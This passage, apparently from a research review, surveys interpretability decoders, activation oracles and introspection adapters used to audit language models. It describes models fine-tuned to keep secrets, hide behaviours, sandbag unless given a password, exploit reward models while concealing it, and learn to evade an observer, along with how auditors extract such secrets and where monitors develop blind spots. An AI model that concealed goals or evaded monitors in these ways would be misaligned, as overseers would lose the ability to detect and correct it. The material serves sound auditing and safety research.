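L = −log p(e | q) + λ · KL

where e is the explanation, q is the question, and the KL term measures how far the model's ordinary answers have moved from those of the original model. The weight λ sets how strongly training resists that movement.

The model's behaviour still changed slightly during training, so for some questions the explanation in the training data was no longer correct. In those cases, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time on questions with hints, 82 per cent on moral judgements of people's stories and 63 per cent on refusals. With λ set to zero, the behaviour changed more, and the explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than the trained model's.

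Guo and colleagues also copied activations between pairs of prompts to see whether the same internal changes affected answers and explanations. The effects on the two had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the KL term. So the trained model seems to produce its explanations partly from the computation that produces its answers. This is encouraging for self-report, but the questions only tested whether one specified piece of the input changed an answer. Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model has access to all of its internal computation.

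A separate activation decoder may not benefit in the same way. In these experiments, changing the model's weights altered both its behaviour and its explanations. A separate decoder's weights stay fixed when the developer continues to train the target model, so the labels it was trained on can go out of date with nothing to correct the decoder.

Behavioural training can also make a model's self-reports less useful as a separate check. After the observer's training, asking the assistant directly became more reliable, with AUROC rising from 0.776 to 0.892. But the assistant and the observer share weights, and the same labels have now influenced both. If they agree that a piece of code is honest, the second answer adds less confidence than one from a separately trained system would.

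The researchers don't know whether the observer reports internal states or has become good at modelling the assistant. Its training labels come only from visible outputs, so it could score well either way. They also didn't test it on models fine-tuned to have hidden objectives, where a good model of the assistant's usual behaviour would be least likely to help. They recommend against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer, just as the model in Google's run learned not to mention its shortcuts.

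## Labels from planted facts and secrets

Experimenters can train a fact into a model and then train the model not to disclose it, so that its internal state differs from its outputs about itself.

### Teaching a model to keep a secret

Experimenters can fine-tune a model on conversations in which its advice always suits a woman, although no message mentions the user's gender. They can add conversations in which the user asks whether the model knows their gender and it answers that it doesn't. This training sets what the model knows separately from what it says it knows. The label "the user is a woman" contradicts the model's answer every time, so a decoder that predicts what the model says it knows gets every example wrong.

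Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that choosing what a model will learn and then training it to match is much easier than the difficult task of examining a fine-tuned model to work out what it has learned.

The label records what the experimenters tried to teach, which may differ from what the model learned. When Karvonen and colleagues taught models the tastes of fictional people, the models answered over 80 per cent of open questions about those tastes correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A label such as "Her favourite food is pizza" is therefore accurate when the model answers open questions but doubtful when it answers yes-or-no questions.

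The best-known secret-keeping models come from Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families:

- Hidden word: 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B play a guessing game called Taboo. Each gives hints about its own secret word, such as "gold" or "cloud", and never writes it. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations either, so the model has to infer it from the hints.
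- User's gender: versions of the same model answer personal questions as if the user were a man, or as if the user were a woman, and deny knowing which.
- Encoded instruction: a version of Llama-3.3-70B receives an instruction written in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. It follows the instruction and never reveals it.

In the first two families the secret is in the weights. In the third it is in the prompt, in coded form.

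Cywiński and colleagues then tried to extract the secrets with various techniques. The most effective ones needed no access to the models' internals. In these, the investigator writes the beginning of a message, such as "The secret is", and lets the model continue it. The models had learned to deny their secrets when asked, but this training did not reliably stop them from completing a sentence that had already started to reveal the secret.

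### What activation oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on all three families. The oracle identified the hidden word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On the encoded instruction, it was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best such method. The oracle also matched or beat the best text-based method on two of the three families.

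The earlier methods used pipelines of up to four steps, tuned by hand for each family, while the oracle received only the activations and one question. However, the researchers wrote two versions of each question and used a separate set of prompts to choose between them. The oracle also missed the hidden word four times out of five, which makes it a weak auditing tool by itself, although its score on this task improved when it received the activation from a single token instead of those from the whole prompt.

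The planted secrets were only a test here. No training label contained one, so the results don't show how well planted secrets would work as labels.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also uses a planted trait in this way. The researchers ask an oracle trained with the original recipe whether a specially trained model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. They present the two options in both orders, because a language model may favour whichever comes last.

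### Fictional people with real or invented tastes

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* introduced a planted-fact test called PersonaQA. The researchers invented people and gave each one a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned a target model on generated biographies and interviews containing these facts. The target then read text that named a person without giving the facts, and a decoder that had never seen the biographies answered questions about that person from the target's activations.

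There were three versions of the dataset. In the correlated version, people's attributes fit the stereotypes their names suggest. The shuffled version redistributes the same attributes at random, so a name is no longer a clue. In the invented version, the attributes are made up as well as the people. Averaging the six attributes for Llama 3 gives these accuracies:

| Version | Text-only model | Patchscopes | Decoder trained on LatentQA |
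|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the correlated version, the trained decoder named the right country 72 per cent of the time. The text-only model, which had not seen the biographies either, got 36 per cent from the names, and its score may be too low because its long answers often ran past the limit for scoring. The 72 per cent figure alone therefore doesn't show that the decoder was reading the biographies' contents from the activations.

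When the target model had learned the shuffled facts, the decoder's answers still matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones. The decoder was apparently recovering the name from the activations and guessing the facts from it. Patchscopes appears to do better, but it produced one answer for each layer of the decoder and was counted as correct if any of them was right. Most of its successes were on sports and board games, where there are few likely answers.

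The zeros on the invented version are striking because the researchers confirmed that the target had learned those facts, but they may also reflect an unusually hard task. A decoder that has learned how models represent pizza can name pizza from that representation, but to name a dish that exists only in the target's training data, it would have to spell an unfamiliar word from whatever trace the fine-tuning left. A decoder could fail at that and still read familiar concepts.

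### Facts that only the decoder knew

The researchers next enlarged the invented dataset to 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. To give the decoder the knowledge it had lacked, they trained its model on the biographies before training it on LatentQA. Its average accuracy rose from zero to 24 per cent. A linear probe on the same target's activations averaged 25 per cent.

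This could mean that a decoder needs to have learned a vocabulary before it can report what it reads. To test whether the decoder was reading the activations at all, the researchers gave it activations from a target that had not been trained on the biographies. A faithful decoder should score zero here, because the target has no information about these people, but this one averaged 27 per cent.

The decoder did about as well whether or not the target had learned the facts. In both cases it could recover the name from the activations and answer from what it had learned in its own training. Because each attribute had at most ten values, it could also reach 10 per cent accuracy or more by guessing from a memorised list. Neither method shows what the target has learned beyond the name in its input.

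The same confound arose with the fictional Oxford study, because that decoder started as a copy of the fine-tuned model under investigation. Karvonen and colleagues avoided it by building their oracles from the original model and applying them to the fine-tuned one. Those oracles were never trained on the planted facts, so a correct answer has to come from the activations or a lucky guess.

### The PersonaQA replication

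Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of PersonaQA because the original data were not public. Their version covers 100 people, with 500 biographies and interviews for each. For example, Maria Silva's favourite food might be pizza and her favourite board game mancala. The target model receives only the text "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle answers questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

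On three open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with no decoder training to about 14 per cent with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was about 35 per cent. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so a random guess would be right roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the time. The untrained score is therefore close to chance, and the trained oracles' scores are clearly above it.

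This does not necessarily contradict the earlier zeros, because the replication used shuffled attributes, all of them real foods, sports and so on. The comparable figure from the first study is the trained decoder's 4 per cent on shuffled attributes. The replication has no results on invented attributes.

Several other differences could explain the rise from 4 to 14 per cent. The first study trained its decoder on LatentQA alone, while the oracles trained on about a million examples of several kinds. The first study also averaged results over layers 1 to 15 of an 8B model, while the replication read from the middle layer and included a 70B model. The targets may also have differed in how thoroughly they learned their facts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for Haiku's higher score, along with differences in how they trained its oracles.

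It is also unclear how high a perfect decoder could score, because the activations over a bare name may not contain the facts, and there were too few examples of each attribute to train a linear probe for comparison. The replication supports the modest claim that some information that exists only in a target's weights reaches its activations, and that an oracle whose own weights lack this information can sometimes decode it.

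### Oracles trained on models that hide a word

An oracle trained on a secret-keeping model reads the secret less well than an oracle trained on the original model, even though it was trained on a million examples of how the secret-keeping model represents things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* measured this difference in detail.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play the guessing game with one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative copies gave hints, and strict copies refused attempts to extract the word. The researchers trained one oracle on activations from the original Qwen3-8B and others on activations from the word-hiding copies. They asked each oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?"

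They recorded the test activations over the target's replies in five situations. Averaging over the five words gives these rates of exact recovery for cooperative targets fine-tuned on nothing but the game:

| What the target was doing | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracle trained on a model hiding another word | Oracle trained on a model hiding the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
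| Thinking of the word silently, on request | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Responding to demands for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed reply such as "I understand" | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row gives the paper's headline figures. A caption describes them as averages over all the situations, but they match the detailed results for hints alone. Hints are the easiest case, since an oracle can recover "it grows on trees" from the activations and guess "leaf".

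The fixed replies remove that shortcut because they are the same for every target. With these replies, the oracle trained on the original model still found the word in about two-thirds of cases, which is good evidence that it was reading something other than the reply. The oracles trained on word-hiding models almost completely lost this ability, even for words that the models they were trained on had not been hiding.

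An oracle's blind spot depends on which model it was trained on. The researchers made a target model that hid both "leaf" and "moon" and recorded its activations while it gave hints. The oracle trained on the leaf model gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.011 and "moon" 0.239. The oracle trained on the moon model gave "leaf" 0.069 and "moon" 0.143. Each oracle gave the word hidden by its own training model a lower probability than the other oracle did, although both read the same activations.

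The differences were much smaller for strict targets. Recovery from hints was 44 per cent for the oracle trained on the original model, 39 per cent for oracles trained on another word and 37 per cent for those trained on the same word.

### Where the word gets lost

The word could have been lost before the oracle processed it, or the oracle could have represented it but failed to output it. To find out which, the researchers trained linear probes on the oracles' activations to identify which of the five words the target was hiding. On hints, the probes were about 93 per cent accurate near the end of the oracle, whether or not the oracle had a blind spot. Yet when the researchers used the logit lens to convert the same activations into output tokens, the median rank of "leaf" was 3 in the ordinary oracle and 8,788 in the oracle trained on the leaf model.

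The probes could score well by recognising which target the activations came from, because the same fine-tuned targets supplied both the training and the test examples. The paper acknowledges this weakness for its probes on the targets, and it seems to apply to the probes inside the oracles too.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers undid the changes that training had made to six consecutive layers of an oracle. When they did this for layers 18 to 23, the probability of the hidden word rose to between 1.5 and 3 times its previous level for all five oracles. For "flag", it rose from about 0.25 to about 0.73. The information must have reached the oracle, since undoing part of its training was enough to make the answer more likely. The test used only 20 recorded hints for each word.

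An auditor would get little warning of this failure. On leaf hints, the oracle with the blind spot usually chose a different word from the ordinary oracle, but it gave its first choice an average probability of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary oracle.

### Whether the secret has to be in the labels

All the oracles were trained on the same questions and labels, taken from the original activation-oracle recipe, and differed only in which model supplied the activations. The labels came from nearby text, properties of passages and system prompts. A word such as "moon" could appear in a label if a web page mentioned it, but no label identified it as the model's secret.

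The paper concludes that an oracle can pick up its own habits of reporting and omission from its training. It traces the omission to the middle layers but doesn't establish what in the training causes it. The explanation suggested earlier, in which training treats a constant trace of the secret as noise, can be made more exact. Suppose every activation from the moon model is

h = u + s

where u depends on the text and s is a fixed trace of the secret. The labels depend only on u. If s leads the oracle to give "moon" a probability of 0.2 when the label is some other word, the remaining words share 0.8, and the loss is higher by −log 0.8, or about 0.22. Training can remove that cost by teaching the oracle to disregard s.

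Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The researchers compared the activations of the word-hiding models and the original on unrelated questions, then used the logit lens to see which tokens the average difference favoured. Out of about 152,000 tokens, "moon" ranked 352nd, "wave" 716th, "leaf" 734th and "flag" 3,770th, so the fine-tuning leaves a faint trace of these words even when the target is doing arithmetic. But "book" ranked around 47,000th, and the oracle trained on the book model still developed a blind spot. A constant trace of "moon" also doesn't explain why an oracle trained on the moon model loses "leaf" when the reply is fixed. Word-hiding models may share a broader trace of playing the game, which their oracles also learn to ignore, but the researchers didn't test this.

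In the study, the damage came from training an oracle with a secret that was always in the activations and never in the labels. This is consistent with a rule that a secret must appear in the labels whenever it is present in the training activations, but the study doesn't establish that rule, because the researchers never trained an oracle with the secret in its labels. Labelling the secret isn't always necessary, since the best oracle had the secret in neither its labels nor its activations.

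Adding the secret to the labels would be useless if there were only one secret. An oracle trained only on activations from a model whose secret is "moon" can reach a very low loss by memorising that answer and ignoring the activations. The training data need many models with different secrets, so that the oracle has to use the activations to identify the right one.

### Training on thousands of planted behaviours

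Goel and colleagues built such a dataset, although they used it to train a model to describe itself. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each to bring up a different topic, such as the NBA. Each copy did this only if the user's message began with a code containing three secret digits. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any of the copies. With the adapter in place, a copy should answer "What topic were you trained on?" with its own topic. In symbols, they minimised

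L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

where Mᵢ is one of the n training copies, yᵢ its topic, q the question and A the adapter, which is the same for all of them. The adapter can't memorise a single answer, because the right answer changes with the copy.

On a scale from 1 to 5, 100 copies of Qwen3-4B kept out of the adapter's training scored 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when asked the same question without it. The adapter also worked when an invisible character triggered the topic instead of a code, so it hadn't simply learned to recognise the codes.

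The topic adapter failed to transfer to a different kind of planted fact. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to report the headline behind a set of news stories that a model had learned. This adapter scored 4.22 on headlines but only 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. The two low scores are close to those from asking a model with no adapter. Training on planted labels may therefore teach an adapter to read only a very specific kind of fact, at least when all the training examples look alike.

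Goel and colleagues also retrained the topic adapter to report the three secret digits. It got none of 100 right on any of five models. They suggest that a model can store a test for a code without storing the code in a form it can state, just as a program can check a password against a scrambled copy. Auditors may therefore find it harder to read the conditions under which a model misbehaves than the misbehaviour itself.

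### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended this approach to a much wider range of behaviours. They built nearly 700 fine-tuned models in eight categories. Some downplay fire safety, some always recommend the cheapest house, and some answer maths questions correctly only when given a password. For most of these models, the researchers gave the original model a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected example replies, and used another model to remove those that didn't show it. The labels are first-person descriptions such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".

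The researchers trained the adapter on these labels, then ran it on additional models and had a judge score its reports. In a second stage, they trained it to favor accurate reports over inaccurate ones.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Other researchers had trained the models not to confess these behaviours. An AI investigator talked to each model with the help of one auditing tool, then listed ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the introspection adapter, 53 per cent with the next-best tool, and 44 per cent with the best tool that used the models' internals. Activation oracles were among the tools the adapter beat.

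These answers are self-reports, since they come from the target model with a few weights added. They aren't circular, because the experimenters chose the self-description each training model should give, and the labels contradict the AuditBench models' answers to direct questions. Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out information the models already contain. Adding just one fixed vector at a single layer of Qwen3-14B more than doubled the rate of correct self-description.

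The adapter's main weakness is that it often reports a behaviour from its training set when a model has none of those behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues say this is especially common with the original, unmodified model. The adapter's reports also depend on the mixture of training labels. Adding 100 models with harmless roles to the training set reduced the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench's misaligned models from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent, perhaps because the adapter had learned that most behaviours are benign.

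In an experiment resembling the blind-spot study, they used an AuditBench model with a hidden behaviour as the starting point for all the training models, so the behaviour was present throughout the adapter's training but never in a label. They tried this with two behaviours, which the finished adapter reported 8 and 10 per cent of the time. When they instead introduced the same behaviours after the adapter's training, the rates were 22 and 26 per cent. Without an adapter, the models never reported either behaviour when asked directly, so training on other labels still helped, but the adapter was worse at reporting behaviours that had been present throughout its training.

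Neither adapter decodes activations, but the same models and labels could be used to train a decoder that does. The main difficulty would be that a planted label describes a whole model, while a decoder receives activations from particular tokens. An activation recorded while the fire-safety model does arithmetic may contain nothing about fire. If the label is still "downplays fire risks", the decoder learns to guess, as it does when LatentQA questions ask for details missing from the activations. The developer would need to choose passages where the behaviour is active, or use "nothing unusual here" as the label for passages where it isn't.

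### How realistic planted secrets are

A planted secret is useful for training or testing only if it resembles the secrets an auditor would want to find. Experimenters usually plant one by fine-tuning a finished model on a small, uniform set of examples, so the model may store the secret in an unusually simple way.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with planted facts or behaviours, including six that hide a word. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

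δ = average of (h_finetuned − h_original)

Patchscopes often decoded this vector into words from the planted topic, and adding the vector to the model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI investigator given these clues identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 exchanges. In contrast, the broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace.

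Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. When they removed the component along δ from three models' activations, all three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

This constant vector closely resembles the s in the explanation of the blind spots. The same artificial simplicity could make a planted secret easy for an ordinary oracle to read and easy for an oracle trained on the secret-keeping model to ignore. A goal that developed gradually over a model's main training might leave a much weaker constant trace. Good results on planted secrets could then overstate how well an oracle would find such a goal, and the blind-spot study could overstate how quickly an oracle would learn to ignore it.

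Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data reduces the problem. Minder and colleagues found that one unrelated example for every ten planted ones weakened the traces considerably. But the mixing can also weaken the planted fact, most noticeably in a small Llama model, which makes the label less likely to be true.

Mixing also had an effect in the blind-spot study. When ordinary conversations made up half of the cooperative targets' fine-tuning data, the three recovery rates on hints went from 94, 71 and 35 per cent to 78, 73 and 66 per cent. The secret became harder for the ordinary oracle to read, and most of the blind spot disappeared. With fixed replies, the rates were 84, 33 and 15 per cent, so a large gap remained.

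This objection applies less to Karvonen and colleagues' results than to many others. General chat made up 90 per cent of the training data for their models with a hidden word or a hidden belief about gender. They also tested oracles on models trained to give bad financial, medical or sporting advice, for which half of the training data was general chat. An AI investigator using an oracle averaged about 2 out of 5 on these models, meaning that it could identify the field of the advice but could not tell that anything was wrong with it. The researchers still describe their fine-tuned models as narrow, because ordinary training changes a model in many more ways at once.

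*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which includes activation oracles among its tools, reports that the training method used to plant content in a model strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret that model. A decoder's score on one set of secret-keeping models may therefore not carry over to another set trained differently to keep the same secrets.

Mixing in other data leaves a planted secret as simple as before, whereas real goals may consist of many connected habits. Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapter on models that each had a single behaviour to report, then tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit dozens of flaws in reward models and to conceal that it did so. With the adapter, the model described 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never mentioned the aim behind them, which was to get a high score.

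## Labels from interventions and from other interpretability tools

Experimenters can be surer of a change they make directly to a model's activations while it runs than of what a model learned when they fine-tuned a secret into it. Without relying on the target model's account of itself, they know which vector they added at layer 20, for example, and can record how the output changes when they swap one activation for another.

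A label also needs words, and these often come from somewhere else:

| Label | What the experimenter knows | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|
| "Sentence 4" | Where the vector went in | The position itself |
| "The output changes to Italy" | What the model output after a swap | The output itself |
| "London" | Which vector went in | The prompts behind the vector |
| "Comparisons or contrasts" | Which passages activate a direction | A language model's summary of those passages |

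### Adding a known direction

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to report concepts injected into their own activations. To get a vector for London, they recorded the activation at the end of "Tell me about London" and subtracted the average activation for 152 neutral words. They then added this vector v to the residual stream h about two-thirds of the way through the model,

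h ← h + αv

where α is the strength of the injection. The label was a report that an injection had occurred and that it was about London. In a quarter of the examples the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one, and in another quarter there was only random noise or no injection.

The models were trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. The best of the seven models, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of injections, up from 7.9 per cent before training. It named the concept in 71.2 per cent of cases and raised no false alarms on clean prompts. After training, Llama 3 8B detected 43.3 per cent of injections and named the concept in 29.1 per cent of cases.

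These models report on themselves, but a developer could give the same vectors and labels to a separate decoder. An injected vector makes a model more likely to talk about the concept the vector represents, so a model may say "London" without having noticed anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested injections without training, raises this problem for prompts such as "What are you thinking about?" The problem weakens the case that a model is introspecting, but it matters less for a decoder, which only has to turn the vector into words.

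The trained models recognised only vectors similar to those in training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested them on vectors from ten other extraction methods, rescaled to the same length. Gemma 2 9B detected 96 per cent of the vectors from a method whose directions closely matched the training vectors, but 1 per cent of those from principal component analysis, whose directions were quite different. A developer who derives every training vector with one method may therefore get a model that recognises only vectors similar to the ones that method produces.

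Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, avoided names altogether. They showed a model ten numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and minimised

L = −log p(i | prompt)

where i is the number of that sentence. Averaged over layers and strengths, the accuracy of a 1B Llama model rose from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent, where chance is 10 per cent. The gains were smaller for larger models, from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent at 3B and from 16.8 to 28.3 per cent at 8B.

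The question was which sentence had the injection, because yes-or-no answers had proved misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, an injection raised the probability of "yes" as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment as when it was about the injection. Training on the label "yes" could have rewarded that bias.

Adding the concept's name to the label made the models worse at locating the injection, with accuracy falling from 34.7 to 20.2 per cent for the 3B model. But the training still needed vectors that represented concepts. Training with random noise raised the 1B model's accuracy to only 14.9 per cent and did not improve the two larger models. The injection's position is about as certain as a label can be, but it trains a decoder only to find a disturbance, not to describe its meaning.

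The disturbances can also be unnaturally large. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports steering vectors, which researchers add to change a model's output, with lengths of 210.80 and 20.22 in two models. The median natural changes in those models' activations were 2.74 and 0.78, so the vectors were about 77 and 26 times as long. In the London experiments, where a strength of 1 adds the vector at its measured size, Gemma detected almost no injections below strength 1 and over 90 per cent at strength 2. Good results on strong injections may be poor evidence about states that the model produces unaided.

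### Where a direction gets its name

The experimenter knows the vector but has to trust that its name describes it accurately. *Latent Introspection* (2026) derives vectors by comparing prompts that ask a model to talk about a concept, such as cats, with prompts that ask it to talk about anything. The researchers then add each vector to the model's activations while it writes, to check, for example, that the "cat" vector makes it talk about cats.

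That check is worth making before a developer uses the name as a label. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) describes extraction methods as very brittle. Hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer until the researchers changed which tokens or layers they used to derive the vectors. A developer who skipped the check could train a decoder to output "cat" for a vector that has little to do with cats.

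De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, give some idea of how often a vector's name matches its effect. They derived vectors for 334 concepts from texts with and without each concept, and for 119 persona behaviours from pairs of statements. A language model then read eight texts generated while steering with each vector and chose the concept from ten candidates. It was right 85.6 per cent of the time for the text concepts and 86.8 per cent for the persona behaviours, compared with about 99 per cent for genuine examples of each concept. So the names usually describe what the vectors do. The remaining cases include vectors with the wrong name and vectors that failed to steer the model.

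Vectors from persona prompts raise the same doubt as assigned personas. If a developer derives a "deception" vector by telling the target model to deceive a user in one run and to be honest in another, the vector may represent playing a deceptive character, or the instruction itself, rather than deception. Ferrara's "pain" direction may also have been mislabeled.

### Recording the effect of a swap

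When researchers swap some of a model's activations for others, the model's output after the swap supplies the label. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and, at one token, replaced the activations in a quarter of the layers with an average taken from "Rome is the capital of". They recorded whether the most likely next word changed, and to what. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict the result, for example that the output changes to "Italy", from the sentence, the location of the swap and the inserted vector.

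They also used labels from removing a hint in a multiple-choice question, the method that Guo and colleagues later developed further. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both whether the output changed and what it became:

| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Effect of a swap | Effect of removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
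| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

These labels often contradict the target's self-report. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that its answer changed in about half. A decoder that learned to repeat the untrained model's predictions would get at least four in ten of these examples wrong.

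The label "changes to Italy" records only the effect of one swap, not what the original activation meant. The swap may also have put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. A model can predict part of the label by recovering "Rome" from the inserted vector and supplying "Italy" from memory, as with Italy and the euro. But it can't tell from general knowledge whether a swap at a particular layer and token has any effect. On that part alone, the trained Qwen scored 80.2 out of 100 and the trained Llama 73.9, so a different model could learn much of even this skill.

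### Names borrowed from sparse autoencoders

The remaining labels in Li and colleagues' work came from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild an activation from a few directions in a long list:

h ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + ... + z_m w_m

Each direction w belongs to one feature, z is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training keeps most of the z values at zero. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders in which about 80 of 65,000 features were active at a typical token.

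The autoencoder finds the directions but doesn't name them. A person or a language model has to name each one by looking at the inputs where it is most active and noting what they have in common, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. Neuronpedia, a public website, has large collections of names that language models wrote this way. A developer can use a direction as the activation and its name as the label.

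A feature's name therefore has the same weakness as other labels from text. Suppose a feature is active whenever the target model conceals something from a user. The passages that activate it might look like ordinary helpful replies, and the labeller would probably write "helpful responses from an assistant". If the labeller sees only web pages, the feature may never be active in a context that reveals what it represents.

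Many names are wrong even for ordinary features. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that scored zero for agreement with the Neuronpedia name. They attributed the score to an error by the trained model in 27 per cent of cases and to a noisy or incorrect name in about 43 per cent. The rest involved mistakes by the judge or features too rarely active to describe well. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The trained model correctly described comparisons and contrasts, but the Neuronpedia name referred to technical terms about computation.

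In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to filter the names before training, keeping those that were specific and well supported by the passages. After training on 48,000 pairs, a 27B model's names agreed with the reference names for 52.3 per cent of new features that met the same standard. Agreement was 36.4 per cent after training on 1,500 pairs and 1.6 per cent before training. With 12,000 pairs, the best scores rose with model size, from 19.6 per cent at 1B to 32.9 per cent at 4B and 48.1 per cent at 27B.

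Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the reference names does not guarantee accuracy, because those names are themselves inferred from text. For one feature, the reference was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model answered "forever". The trained model's answer was arguably better, because the feature's most strongly activating token was always "forever".

### Whether a model explains itself best

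Li and colleagues also asked whether a model learns to explain its own internals better than another model learns to explain them. They trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on 1,550 features held out from training. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 for agreement with the features' names and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Copying the name of the most similar training feature scored 58.5.

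The gap was wider on whole activations, which were not in the training data. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 on this test and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. The score was the correlation, multiplied by 100, between where a description implied a direction would be active and where it was active. Llama also needed fewer labels. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, it reached 71 per cent of its final agreement score, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its own.

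Close relatives of the target did just as well at naming features, with Llama-3-8B scoring 77.0. For Gemma-2-9B, the chat version described the base model's features better than the base model did, by 57.1 to 43.5. The advantage seems to come largely from the two models using similar vectors for similar things, as Li and colleagues explain. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 12.6 on whole activations when it learned to convert the smaller model's vectors from scratch, and 33.8 when the researchers trained the conversion beforehand.

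This is useful to a developer who doesn't want a decoder to inherit the target's way of describing itself. A decoder built from an earlier or less heavily trained related model may read activations almost as well as one built from the target.

Similar vectors can't explain the 25-point gap on removing hints, because that task supplies only text. Qwen may predict its own answer by running some of the same computation that would produce it, which fits the shared activations that Guo and colleagues later found. However, that comparison included only one other model. Guo and colleagues also found that the labels need not come from the model trained on them. Models trained on explanations of a similarly behaving model from another family often described their own behaviour more accurately than that model's.

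### Learning from pairs of vectors and names

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trained on both feature names and the topics of prompts. They left the language model unchanged and learned only a small adapter, which converts an activation before it enters the prompt. The simplest version is

f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number and b is a vector. For Llama-3.1-8B this has 4,097 adjustable values.

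The topic labels were 49,637 Wikipedia titles. For each title, the researchers recorded the model's activations on "Tell me about [topic]" and subtracted the average. A larger adapter, which could transform each direction separately, produced descriptions whose closest match was the right topic 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent without training. Because the prompt named the topic, a decoder can succeed at this task by recovering the prompt's text from the activations.

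A harder test used questions such as where the author of *The Republic* was born, which Llama answers with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. With a simple adapter trained on topics, the unstated name appeared in at least one description for 91.0 per cent of 500 such questions, compared with 56.4 per cent without training. This is some evidence that training on topic labels also helps with unstated information. But the researchers searched descriptions from every layer and token. Among the questions where both methods succeeded, only about 4 per cent of the trained adapter's descriptions contained the name. The model could also have recovered "the author of *The Republic*" from the activation and worked out the name while describing it.

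The vector b accounts for about 85 per cent of the fall in loss on feature names, even though it is the same for every activation. Much of what the adapter learns from these labels is therefore how a description should look. When Pepper and colleagues wrote the labels in capitals, the adapter produced capitals. The content of a description still has to come from the activation, so a large fall in loss is poor evidence that the adapter has become better at reading activations.

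Training on poor names can still produce better ones. The researchers asked a model to write text matching each description and measured how often the text activated the feature. For a 70B Llama model, text written from the adapter's descriptions did so 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50.0 per cent for the original names. One feature shared the name "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 others, and text written from that name activated it 2 per cent of the time. Text written from the adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", activated it 100 per cent of the time.

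Pepper and colleagues compare this to a regression line, which can be more accurate than the noisy points it is fitted to. The comparison holds for mistakes that vary from feature to feature, but not for a consistent mistake, such as describing concealment as helpfulness.

### What feature names added to activation oracles

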